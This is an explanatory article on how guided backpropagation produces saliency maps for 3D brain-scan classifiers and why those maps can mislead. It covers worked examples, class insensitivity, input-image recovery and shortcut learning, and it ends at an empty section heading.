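# Guided backpropagation for explaining 3D medical-image classifiers: how it works and where it misleads

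## What a saliency map of a 3D scan is meant to show

Guided backpropagation is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that classifies images. It gives every point of an image a score, and the scores form a saliency map, a second image of the same size whose bright areas should mark whatever led the network to its answer. Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 for ordinary photographs. Researchers now also apply it to 3D medical scans, mostly of the brain, hoping to learn which parts of the anatomy a diagnostic model relies on. It is one of many such tools. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviews about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied some explanation method to a deep network.

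Guided backpropagation changes one step of an older calculation, the gradient, so readers can judge it only if they know what the gradient measures on a 3D scan.

### From scan to class score

A volumetric scan is a three-dimensional grid of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Each voxel holds a number for a small box of tissue, and the number's meaning depends on the type of scan. In a T1-weighted scan, the most common kind of structural MRI, it reflects the type of tissue, with white matter appearing bright, grey matter darker and fluid nearly black. In CT, it reflects how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays. Diffusion MRI measures how freely water moves in each voxel, which gives clues to the course of nerve fibres. Functional MRI records a coarser volume every second or so to follow changes in blood oxygen, so a single session produces a long series of volumes.

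3D scans are large inputs. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) used 1,880 T1-weighted scans, each with 160 × 192 × 160 one-millimetre voxels, or 4.9 million numbers per person.

A 3D convolutional network reduces those millions of numbers to a few class scores, one for each possible answer. Most of its computation consists of convolutions, in which a small block of weights, usually 3 × 3 × 3, slides through the volume. At each position, the network multiplies each of the 27 values under the block by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The output is a new volume, called a feature map, with high values where the local pattern matches the weights. Each layer has many such blocks, and each block produces its own feature map.

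The ReLU, an activation function applied between convolutions, passes positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Without some nonlinear step, a stack of convolutions would amount to one large weighted sum. Pooling then shrinks the grid. Max-pooling, the usual form, keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 × 2 block, which halves every side. Souza and colleagues' network does this five times, reducing the grid from 160 × 192 × 160 to 5 × 6 × 5. The last layers combine the remaining values into class scores, and a final softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to one.

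Saliency methods usually start from the class score rather than the probability, because a drop in the other classes' scores is enough to raise the probability of one class (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*).

### The plain gradient

Training a neural network uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, one layer at a time, to find how much each weight affects the error. With the weights fixed, the same procedure can start from a class score and run back to the input, giving the derivative of that score with respect to every voxel. These derivatives make up the plain gradient.

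Simonyan and colleagues turned it into a saliency map, and credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar earlier technique for Bayesian classifiers. Their argument starts from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the image's values plus a constant. There the size of each weight is a natural measure of importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear model:

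S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w plays the part of the weights. Large entries mark the voxels where the smallest change would move the score the most.

Each type of layer has its own backward step. At a convolution, the backward signal passes through the same weights in flipped order. At a max-pooling layer, it goes only to the position that held the maximum. At a ReLU, it continues only if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation modifies the ReLU step.

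Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same calculation in terms of paths. The derivative for one voxel is a sum over every path from that voxel to the class score. Each path adds the product of the weights along it, and a path through an inactive ReLU adds nothing. A single backward pass covers all the paths for all 4.9 million voxels, so the method takes very little compute. Simonyan and colleagues displayed only the absolute values, so their maps cannot distinguish voxels that raise the score from voxels that lower it.

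### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how much a small change to a voxel would change the score. Readers of a saliency map often want to know the voxel's contribution instead, meaning how much of the score came from that voxel.

Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same voxels in opposite orders. Suppose a model with two voxels computes the score 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂, and in one scan x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 1. (The weights come from an example about financial investments by Ancona and colleagues.) The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so a gradient map would show the second voxel almost ten times as bright as the first. But the first voxel contributes 105 of the total score of 115, and the second contributes only 10. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different quantities. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*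 (2022) distinguishes them by their units. Sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output.

In a linear model, multiplying a voxel's weight, which measures sensitivity, by its value gives its contribution to the output, provided that zero is a sensible baseline. This simple conversion doesn't carry over to deep networks, because their output can level off as an input increases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input and one ReLU: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

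Sources differ on where guided maps belong in this scheme. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) groups guided backpropagation with the plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity. Rahman and colleagues put it in a separate class of "signal" methods, which pick out input patterns that activate units in the higher layers. Under either classification, a guided map does not measure how much each voxel contributed to the class score. Its values do not add up to that score, and a bright voxel may not have contributed a large share of it.

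### Rival methods

Studies that test guided maps usually compare them with several alternatives. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the scan, each with random noise added. The resulting map is cleaner but still measures sensitivity. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank reference image to the real scan. Its voxel scores sum to the difference in the classifier's output between the two images, so they measure each voxel's contribution relative to the chosen blank.

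Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is also meant to show how much each voxel contributed to the class score. It starts with that score and passes it back through the layers. In its basic form, each unit divides the share it receives among its inputs according to how much each one supplied.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) traces gradients back only as far as a late convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its average gradient for the chosen class, then adds the weighted maps. The result is specific to the class but coarse. On a 5 × 6 × 5 grid, each cell covers a block of the head 32 millimetres wide.

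Occlusion blanks out one part of the scan, runs the network again and records how far the score falls, so it needs no gradients. The result is easy to interpret, but the method is slow because the network has to run again for every patch. Ancona and colleagues also show on photographs that the map changes with patch size.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map made by any method can be good in two different ways. It is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what experts expect to matter. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction for language models, but it also applies to scans.

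Suppose one hospital supplied most of the Alzheimer's patients in a training set and another supplied most of the healthy volunteers. A network could then reach high accuracy by recognising the scanner. If a network did this but its saliency map highlighted the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, a neurologist would find the map convincing even though it misrepresented how the network classified the scans.

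The map in this example is invented, but the shortcut is a real danger. Souza and colleagues trained a 3D network that identified which of 41 sites a scan came from with 85% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 85% after they matched the brightness distributions of all the scans to a common reference. They warn that a disease classifier trained on such data could be classifying scans by site without anyone noticing, though they did not demonstrate such a case.

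Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, came closer to demonstrating it, using random forests, a simpler kind of classifier. They used scans of 592 people from two studies with very similar scanning protocols, with the groups matched for age and sex. After careful preprocessing, the differences between the two sets of scans were not obvious to the eye, yet a classifier could tell them apart with up to 98.8% accuracy. They then trained classifiers to recognise a person's sex. Accuracy was 82.6% when both sexes were equally represented in both studies. It rose to 94.6% when all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, almost certainly because of differences between the scanners.

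A saliency map that highlights plausible anatomy is weak evidence of what a model has learned, even when the map does reflect the model. Souza and colleagues also trained a site classifier on images that recorded only how far each brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard template. Its SmoothGrad maps highlighted the ventricles and the folds of the cortex, which are among the structures that change most with age. The same maps would have looked plausible for a model that estimated age or detected dementia.

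Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, since a person who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. An explanation, they say, should be judged on whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

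### What researchers want the maps for

One purpose of a saliency map is to find errors in what a network has learned. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained a small 3D network on 990 scans of Alzheimer's patients and 990 of healthy controls. Many studies first delete everything outside the brain from each scan, which is called skull-stripping. The network was 81.6% accurate with skull-stripping and 71.1% accurate without it. When the network was trained on stripped scans, maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the outline of the brain, which the stripping had sharpened.

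To test the finding without relying on the maps alone, the researchers also reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white. This removed nearly all the texture of the tissue, but accuracy at the best threshold was still 81.6%. The outline can be informative, since a shrinking brain changes shape, but a radiologist would hardly expect the model to have learned it. For this kind of work, a map must above all be faithful to the model, and it is most valuable when it shows something that seems implausible to an expert.

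Another aim is to reassure clinicians. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiologist who trusts an AI's cancer diagnosis because the map marks the same tissue that the radiologist finds suspicious. For this purpose, the map has to be readable at a glance and faithful for the individual patient, so an average over many patients is of little help. A map that looks plausible but isn't faithful does the most harm in this setting, because it gives clinicians unfounded confidence. Haufe and colleagues cite studies in which people's trust in an AI after seeing its explanations was unrelated to how well the AI performed.

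Many neuroimaging researchers also want the maps to suggest new markers of disease. A marker has to hold for patients in general, which is one reason studies merge individual maps into a group map. It also has to be a fact about the disease, but even a perfectly faithful map describes only the model.

Haufe and colleagues use a two-variable example to show that a model can rely on a variable unrelated to the disease. In voxel terms, the first voxel contains the disease signal minus scanner noise, and the second contains only that same noise. The best possible model adds the two, which cancels the noise and leaves the disease signal. Both voxels get a weight of 1 and look equally bright on a gradient map, although the second has no connection with the disease. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. In a clinical example from the same paper, a model may have to adjust blood pressure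 for a patient's age, even if age has no bearing on the disease. Anyone who proposes a bright region as a marker therefore has to show separately, from the scans themselves, that the region differs between patients and healthy people.

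## The guided backpropagation rule, step by step

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) originally developed guided backpropagation to see what the higher layers of an image classifier had learned. Their paper, *Striving for Simplicity*, examined which parts of a standard classifier were necessary. They removed max-pooling and instead shrank the grid with convolutions that move two pixels at a time instead of one, without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of their networks without pooling had an error rate of 9.08%, against 9.74% for the pooled network it came from. They then trained a larger network without pooling on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The existing tool for visualizing what its higher layers had learned gave poor images, so they modified it.

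### Where the rule came from

That tool was the DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) built in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show what pattern in an image excites a given unit. It keeps the activation of that one unit, sets the rest of the layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse until it reaches the pixels. Max-pooling has no exact reverse, so the DeconvNet uses recorded positions of the maximum in each block, called switches. At each ReLU, it sets the negative values of the backward signal to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a feature map never holds negative values after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of it shouldn't either. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this ReLU step, the DeconvNet performs the same calculation as the plain gradient.

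The switches tie the DeconvNet's result to a particular image. A network without max-pooling has no switches, and the method then shows average features of the training data, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out. Without switches, Springenberg and colleagues still got clear patterns for the first three layers, but nothing recognisable for the higher ones. They attributed this to invariance, meaning that a unit high in the network responds to many inputs that look quite different, so no single picture can represent them all.

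They solved this by restoring the plain gradient's test at each ReLU, which is whether the unit was active for this image, while keeping the DeconvNet's test. The pattern of active units then replaces the switches. The method is called "guided" because it adds a "guidance signal" from the higher layers to ordinary backpropagation.

The researchers visually compared the plain gradient, the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. They added max-pooling to the trained network to give the DeconvNet its switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without pooling, while the DeconvNet failed completely without it. Because adding pooling after training might have put the DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they also tried a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner images.

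"Striving for Simplicity" claims only that guided backpropagation produces "sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions". Some of its pictures start from the units just before the softmax, which are effectively class scores, but always from the most active one. The paper does not test whether choosing another class would change the map, or whether changing the highlighted pixels would change the classification. It also states that the method computes an "imputed version" of the gradient instead of the true one. Using the maps to explain a network's decisions goes beyond anything the paper tested.

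### Three rules at a ReLU

Let z be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass, and let R be the signal that reaches the ReLU from the layer above on the backward pass. The rules differ in when they let R continue towards the image.

| Rule | Signal that continues | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | The unit was active |
| DeconvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | The signal is positive |
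| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | Both |

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes the guided rule as two masks, one that keeps active units and one that keeps positive signals. The guided rule therefore passes only positive signals at active units. The plain gradient also passes negative signals at active units, and the DeconvNet also passes positive signals at inactive units.

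*Understanding How ConvNets See*, a set of lecture slides by Guerzhoy (2016), gives the usual reason for blocking negative signals. Units act as detectors of image features, and the viewer wants to know what a unit has detected. The plain gradient can hide this, because a pixel affects the unit along many paths. If a network checks for kittens everywhere in a photograph, the same pixel may support a kitten in one position and rule out a kitten in another, and the two effects may cancel. Guided backpropagation removes the negative effects, so the pixel shows up. This helps a viewer see which features are present, but the cancelled value is the correct measure of how the score depends on the pixel.

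Software can also differ in where it applies the rule, so two studies that name the same method may have computed different maps. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), for example, tried the rule both at every ReLU and only at those in the convolutional layers.

### One full backward pass

To make a guided map of a scan, a program goes through these steps:

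1. It runs the scan through the network and records which ReLUs were active and which position held the maximum in each pooling block.
2. It chooses a class and starts with a signal of 1 at that class score and 0 at all the others.
3. It sends the signal back through the last layer, so that each unit below receives its own weight in the chosen score.
4. At each ReLU, it keeps the signal only where the unit was active and the signal is positive.
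5. At convolutions and max-pooling layers, it handles the signal just as the plain gradient does.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 down to the first convolution, whose weights spread the signal over the voxels.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the passage through one layer as a formula. With slightly simpler indices it reads:

rₗ₋₁ = Wₗᵀ [Mₗ rₗ]⁺

Here rₗ is the signal at the output of layer l. Mₗ sets it to zero at inactive units, the brackets with the plus sign set negative values to zero, and Wₗᵀ carries the remainder back through the layer's weights. Without the plus sign, the formula gives the plain gradient. The signal at a unit is the sum of its positive and negative influences on the layers above, so the rule blocks a unit only if that sum is negative.

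The finished map can hold negative values because, in each layer, the program removes the negative signals before it applies the weights. No ReLU follows the first convolution's weights in the backward pass, so the negative values they produce stay in the map. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, express the map as a sum of copies of the first layer's filters (its blocks of weights). Each copy sits where its filter was active and is multiplied by a factor that is never negative. A filter that detects edges has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so it leaves both positive and negative values in the map.

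A negative value in a guided map therefore means that lowering the voxel's intensity would, on balance, strengthen the first-layer units that the backward pass has kept. It does not mean that the voxel is evidence against the class.

### A worked example

A network with two voxels and three hidden units is small enough to calculate by hand. Take a scan with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1

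h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 0

Score A = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ = −2

The three units receive backward signals equal to their weights in score A, which are 1, −1 and 1. The first two units are active and the third is not.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Map (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from score A | 1 | −1 | 1 | |
| After the plain gradient's rule | 1 | −1 | 0 | (0, −2) |
| After the DeconvNet rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) |
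| After the guided rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, −1) |

The last column follows from the weights inside each unit. Under the guided rule, only h₁ remains. Its weights are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the map is (1, −1).

As long as x₁ is larger than x₂ and both are positive, score A simplifies to (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂. Small changes to the first voxel therefore have no effect on the score, and the plain gradient correctly gives it zero. The guided map marks it as strongly as the second voxel. The guided map also disagrees with an occlusion test. Setting x₁ to zero raises score A from −2 to 0, so by that measure the voxel was lowering the score, yet its guided value is positive. The DeconvNet wrongly gives the second voxel zero, although the score depends entirely on it.

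Suppose the same network has a second class, with score B = h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃ = −8. Near this input, B simplifies to −2x₁ − 4x₂, so its plain gradient is (−2, −4), which is quite different from score A's. The signal at h₂ is now −3 instead of −1, but the guided rule still blocks it, so the map is again (1, −1). The maps are identical because the guided rule discards how strongly h₂ counts against each score, which is the only difference between the two scores.

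Under this rule, the maps of different classes can still differ. A third score, h₂ − h₁, would have a guided map of (1, 1), because different units raise that score. How much the maps differ in a real network therefore has to be measured. Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16, a widely used photograph classifier, on a picture of a tabby cat. When they explained other classes, chosen at random, the plain gradient changed greatly but the guided map stayed almost the same. They attribute this to the guided map partially recovering the input image, whatever the class.

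People cannot easily tell which class a guided map explains either. Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs that each contained two kinds of object, made a map for one kind, and asked 43 online workers which kind the map depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided maps and 53.33% with DeconvNet maps. Guessing would give about 50%, so neither kind of map helped the workers much.

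### What the rule loses

Guided backpropagation discards evidence against a class at every layer. For example, a network might have a unit that responds to a full-sized hippocampus and has a negative weight in the Alzheimer's score. In a healthy volunteer's scan, this unit is active and helps keep the score low, but the guided map of the Alzheimer's score leaves out its influence. A map of the "healthy" score might recover it if the unit has a positive weight there. In a patient's scan, the hippocampus has shrunk and the unit may be inactive, in which case the plain gradient misses its influence too.

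Sundararajan and colleagues published a small network in which a whole input vanishes in this way:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and it falls steadily as x₂ rises. The backward signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is negative, so guided backpropagation assigns x₂ a value of zero at this input and every other. In the worked example, it made the opposite error and marked a voxel that had no local effect. A guided map may therefore highlight voxels where small changes don't affect the classifier's score and leave essential voxels dark.

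The rule also discards some evidence in favour of a class, because a feature can raise the class score by suppressing a unit that lowers it. For example, let u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(5 − u) and the class score S = −v. At x = 2, S is −3 and the plain gradient with respect to x is 1, since the two minus signs cancel. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal at v to zero, so x receives an attribution of zero even though increasing it would raise the score.

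The worked example also shows that the sum of guided scores can be far from the class score. The three-unit network has no constant terms, so multiplying each voxel's plain gradient by its value and summing gives the exact class score, −2 for score A and −8 for score B. The same sum with the guided map gives 1 for both, and the guided values on their own add up to 0. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* explains that, because the DeconvNet suppresses negative evidence, no formula connects its map's values to the classifier's output. The guided rule suppresses negative evidence in the same way.

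A guided map is also not, in general, the derivative of the model. It equals the plain gradient only in special cases, such as in a purely linear model or when no active unit receives a negative signal. Sixt and colleagues note that the extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. With plain gradients, subtracting the map of score B from the map of score A gives the correct map of the difference A − B, which is (2, 2) in the example. The two guided maps, however, are identical, so subtracting them gives (0, 0), although applying the guided rule directly to A − B gives (2, 2). Someone who wants to know why a network preferred one diagnosis to another should therefore explain the difference between the two scores directly, because comparing their guided maps could miss it entirely.

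The map can even depend on details of the network that have no effect on its output. A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) returns zero for every input, just like a network with no connection to x. For positive x, the guided rule keeps the signal from the first term and blocks the signal from the second, so x gets a score of 1 in this network and 0 in the unconnected one. The plain gradient is zero in both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares explanation methods on nine desirable mathematical properties. In its table, guided backpropagation satisfies none of them unconditionally. Under extra conditions it satisfies one, which is that a small change to the input changes the map only slightly. The plain gradient satisfies three unconditionally, including the two that guided backpropagation violates in this example: equivalent networks get equal maps,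 and an input with no influence gets a score of zero.

Other methods with altered backward rules, including a common form of LRP, also depend only weakly on the class, but for a different mathematical reason. They multiply together a series of matrices that have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix for which changing the class can only rescale the map or flip its sign. Guided backpropagation keeps the negative weights in its matrices, so this proof doesn't cover it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory meant to cover both groups.

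### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a repair for the weak class sensitivity. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided map, voxel by voxel, by a Grad-CAM map of the same scan. In symbols, if Aₖ is the k-th feature map of the late layer and αₖ is its average gradient for the chosen class, then

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Guided Grad-CAM = guided map × enlarged Grad-CAM map

Interpolation enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the input. Selvaraju and colleagues got similar results when they multiplied the enlarged grid by a DeconvNet map instead of a guided backpropagation map, but they preferred guided backpropagation because its maps were usually less noisy.

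Researchers give two reasons for multiplying guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review, presents the product as a way to sharpen Grad-CAM's blurry maps. *Interpretable multimodal fusion networks reveal mechanisms of brain cognition* (2020) instead cites its ability to make guided maps specific to a class. *M3d-CAM* (2020), a software library for 3D medical images, includes the method and lists the need for two backward passes as the method's only drawback.

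The product of the guided map and Grad-CAM inherits other drawbacks too. Grad-CAM is never negative, so it acts as a soft mask that brightens, dims or zeroes the guided map without changing its sign. All the detail comes from the guided map, and nearly all the information about the class comes from Grad-CAM. In a 3D network whose last grid has cells 32 millimetres wide, the class can therefore influence the product only at about that scale. If the product shows the crisp outline of a small structure inside one bright cell, the neighbourhood comes from Grad-CAM, but the outline comes from the guided map and might have been much the same for any other class.

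The experiments by Selvaraju and colleagues fit this division of labour. In the test with two objects per photograph, Guided Grad-CAM raised correct answers from 44.44% to 61.23%, and the product of Grad-CAM and the DeconvNet also reached 61.23%. The researchers also measured how well each map's ranking of image regions agreed with an occlusion test on 2,510 photographs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Guided maps scored 0.168, Grad-CAM alone 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261. Grad-CAM alone therefore gave nearly all the improvement over guided maps, and even the best score was low.

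One of their results supports guided maps. They showed 54 people pairs of maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for photographs that both had classified correctly. The viewers rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.00 with guided maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided maps evidently depend to some extent on the network that produced them. But the two networks also differ in design, so the viewers may have been responding to how the maps looked rather than to anything the networks had learned.

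Guided Grad-CAM also inherits Grad-CAM's faults. Grad-CAM's ReLU again discards evidence against the class. Averaging the gradients over a whole feature map can also highlight places that the prediction did not depend on, which Sarpong and Commey list as a known failure. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes a remedy for that failure and cites a further weakness of Guided Grad-CAM. Its maps, like those from guided backpropagation, still looked convincing after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, whereas Grad-CAM by itself passed the same test.

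## Why guided maps resemble the input image

A network with random weights has learned nothing about any class, so if its guided map still looks convincing, the detail must come from the input image. Nie and colleagues (ICML 2018) conclude that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the image, or parts of it, and that the result is unrelated to the network's decision. They prove the recovery for random networks and argue from experiments that much of it carries over to trained ones.

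### A proof for random networks

The proof uses a very small network. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the units. Let yⱼ be the patch of the image at position j, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢⱼₖ the weight that connects this filter's unit at position j to class k. The class score is then

Sₖ = Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼₖ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

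Nie and colleagues assume that every weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, centred on zero, and that N is large.

In this network, the guided map is a sum of filters, one for each unit that is active (wᵢ · yⱼ > 0) and has a positive weight vᵢⱼₖ, which multiplies the filter. The main theorem states that, for large N and apart from an overall scaling,

guided map of class k ≈ x

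where x is the input image. The class k does not appear on the right-hand side, so every class gets the same map.

The reason is easiest to see for a single patch. About half of the random filters are active there. These filters all match the patch's pattern to some degree, but otherwise they have nothing in common. Averaging them cancels the differences and leaves the shared part:

average of the active filters = constant × yⱼ / ‖yⱼ‖

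Here ‖yⱼ‖ is the length of the patch as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Putting all these averages back in their places rebuilds the image.

The guided rule's extra ReLU in the backward pass is essential because it makes all the multipliers positive. The plain gradient uses the same active filters but multiplies about half of them by negative numbers, so the shared pattern cancels and only noise remains. The DeconvNet has positive multipliers but also includes the inactive filters, which cancel the pattern too. With max-pooling, the recorded positions of the maxima mostly belong to active units, so the DeconvNet also recovers the image, though less cleanly.

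Two classes with exactly opposite weights still get the same guided map. The two maps use entirely different units, because every unit that supports one class counts against the other. But each set of units is a large random sample of the active filters, and averaging either set gives back the same image patch.

The resemblance also depends on the small size of convolutional filters. According to Nie and colleagues, the number of filters needed for an error of ε grows roughly as p/ε², where p is the number of weights in one filter. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and they estimate that at most a few thousand such filters would bring the error below 0.1. By contrast, each unit in a fully connected layer has a weight for every value in the image, which comes to 150,528 weights for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

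### Experiments on photographs

Nie and colleagues first tested the theorem on a photograph of a tabby cat, using a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. The guided map showed a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and the DeconvNet gave noise. All three methods gave noise on a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even when the fully connected network had 70,000 hidden units and the photograph was reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the guided map was worse than that of a convolutional network with only 64 filters. Each of those 64 filters had 147 weights, so a recognisable picture needs far fewer filters than the formula suggests.

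They then compared random and trained versions of VGG-16. The guided map from the random version reproduced the fine details of the whole photograph, while the map from the trained version left out much of the background. To measure the influence of the class, they took 10,000 photographs, picked two classes at random for each, and computed the distance between the maps for those classes. For both networks, the average distance was much larger with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation.

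Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) measured the same effect in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. For each photograph, they compared VGG-16's map for the highest-scoring class with its map for the lowest-scoring class. The average similarity was 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.44 for the plain gradient. The methods differ only in whether they block negative signals, so the blocking must cause the difference. A form of LRP that favours positive contributions also scored 0.99, and removing that preference lowered its score to 0.59.

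This similarity measure compares the directions of edges, so it could miss a change of class that only made one object brighter. Khakzar and colleagues therefore ran a second test on photographs with several kinds of object, checking whether the brightest point of each object's map fell on that object. With guided maps it did 48.7% of the time, and 47.5% when they used the top class's map for every object. With the plain gradient, the same substitution lowered the rate from 52.7% to 45.1%. The brightest point of a guided map therefore hardly depended on the class, although the plain gradient's did not depend on it much in this test either.

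Another check uses adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided map stayed almost the same even though it was now computed for a different class.

An unchanged map is not always a fault, since a network may use the same region whichever answer it gives. A model that detects shrinkage of the hippocampus, for example, has to use the hippocampus in every scan. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) reports that Rieke and colleagues considered it reasonable for a 3D network to produce similar maps for Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. But this doesn't explain why a random network's map shows a clear picture of a cat.

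### What "partial" means in a trained network

Trained weights are far from random, so the theorem no longer applies directly. The first-layer filters of a trained photograph classifier mostly detect edges. A patch without an edge activates few of them and tends to vanish from the map. Higher layers remove more patches, those whose patterns don't activate their units. The map recovers only part of the image because it keeps only patches linked to the class score by an unbroken chain of active units with positive backward signals.

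To find out which layers remove the patches, Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 its trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after that. As they extended the trained weights through the convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Extending them past the last convolutional block made almost no difference, so the final layers, which turn image features into class scores, had little influence on the map. Other researchers use weight randomisation as a formal test of saliency methods.

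Nie and colleagues' theoretical explanation for why the class hardly changes the guided map is weaker than their experiments. They argue that all units in the first fully connected layer have nearly the same guided map because their weights have similar distributions, and they show histograms of two units' weights as evidence. But two units can have the same distribution of weights in different arrangements and so respond to different patterns. For trained networks, the claim that the class hardly matters therefore rests on measurements.

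Their conclusion that the maps are unrelated to the network's decisions is also somewhat too strong, because which patches survive depends on what the convolutional layers have learned. In a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, those layers serve all the classes, so the surviving patches reveal little about any one of them. In a network trained only to separate patients from healthy people, the surviving patches may be more relevant to the decision. Even then, the guided map would mainly show what the convolutional layers detect, not whether the final layers used a detected feature or which diagnosis it supported.

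### How the signal from later layers can disappear

Sixt and colleagues studied a broader group of methods that modify the backward pass and found that nearly all of them, including guided backpropagation, give maps that barely depend on the weights in later layers.

Their proof for rules with no negative matrix entries, such as the z⁺ rule of LRP, says that a long product of the layers' matrices approaches, under mild conditions, a matrix of rank one:

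A₁ A₂ ⋯ Aₙ → c γᵀ

Let v be the signal that starts at the class scores. The map is then c multiplied by the number γᵀv, and only this number depends on the class.

The signals of two classes can converge quickly. Suppose they start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The cosine similarity of two signals is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point in the same direction.

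| Layers passed | Signal from class A | Signal from class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Sixt and colleagues use the same idea to measure the effect in real networks. They backpropagate two random signals from a late layer to the image and track the cosine similarity between them along the way.

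Guided backpropagation falls outside this proof, and Sixt and colleagues describe its problem as a "different failure", caused by the extra ReLU. Their evidence about guided maps is therefore experimental, and comes from VGG-16, the deeper network ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat it as an empirical finding that guided maps are insensitive to the weights. "When Explanations Lie" provides good evidence that guided maps for photograph classifiers depend little on later layers, but it doesn't prove that this is always the case.

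### Do the arguments carry over to 3D scans?

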